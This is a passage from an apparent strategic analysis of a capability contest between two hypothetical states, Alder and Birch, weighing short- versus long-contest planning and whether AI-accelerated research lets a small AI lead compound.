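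An analyst who doesn't know how long the contest will last can work out when the lead would change hands. For Alder and Birch, that takes roughly eight years, or five if Birch builds quickly. The analyst then has to judge only whether the contest is likely to last longer than that, which is much easier than predicting when it will end. If the lead never changes hands under any reasonable assumptions, the contest's length hardly matters.

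This method won't help much if the estimated crossing point ranges from two years to never. It also treats the risks as unequal, because a state that loses badly in the first three months may have no chance to use its factories later, while a state that survives can change its plans. Governments therefore have a good reason to secure enough fielded capability to survive a short crisis before they invest for a long one, even if they think a long one is more likely.

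The period a decision will affect is often easier to identify than the length of the contest. An official deciding whether to pay for a power line that opens in 2032 should compare the states from 2032 onward, because the line can't affect anything earlier. An official choosing a backup model for hospitals should look at the next few weeks.

A harder objection is that a small lead in AI might grow every year if the best models can do most of the research on their successors. The state with the best models would then win the long contest as well as the short one. The research organization METR estimates that Anthropic's research has accelerated over the past year and that AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half because some of the acceleration may have come from extra chips for experiments, which Anthropic would have had good reason to give its faster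 researchers.

Both estimates make Birch's position at ten years less secure than the table suggests. On METR's estimate, Alder's better models would help it pull away. On Tadepalli's estimate, much of the advantage would come from compute, and Alder has several times as much as Birch for most of the decade. Birch would have to hope that Alder's discoveries kept leaking, as those of American companies seem to have so far.
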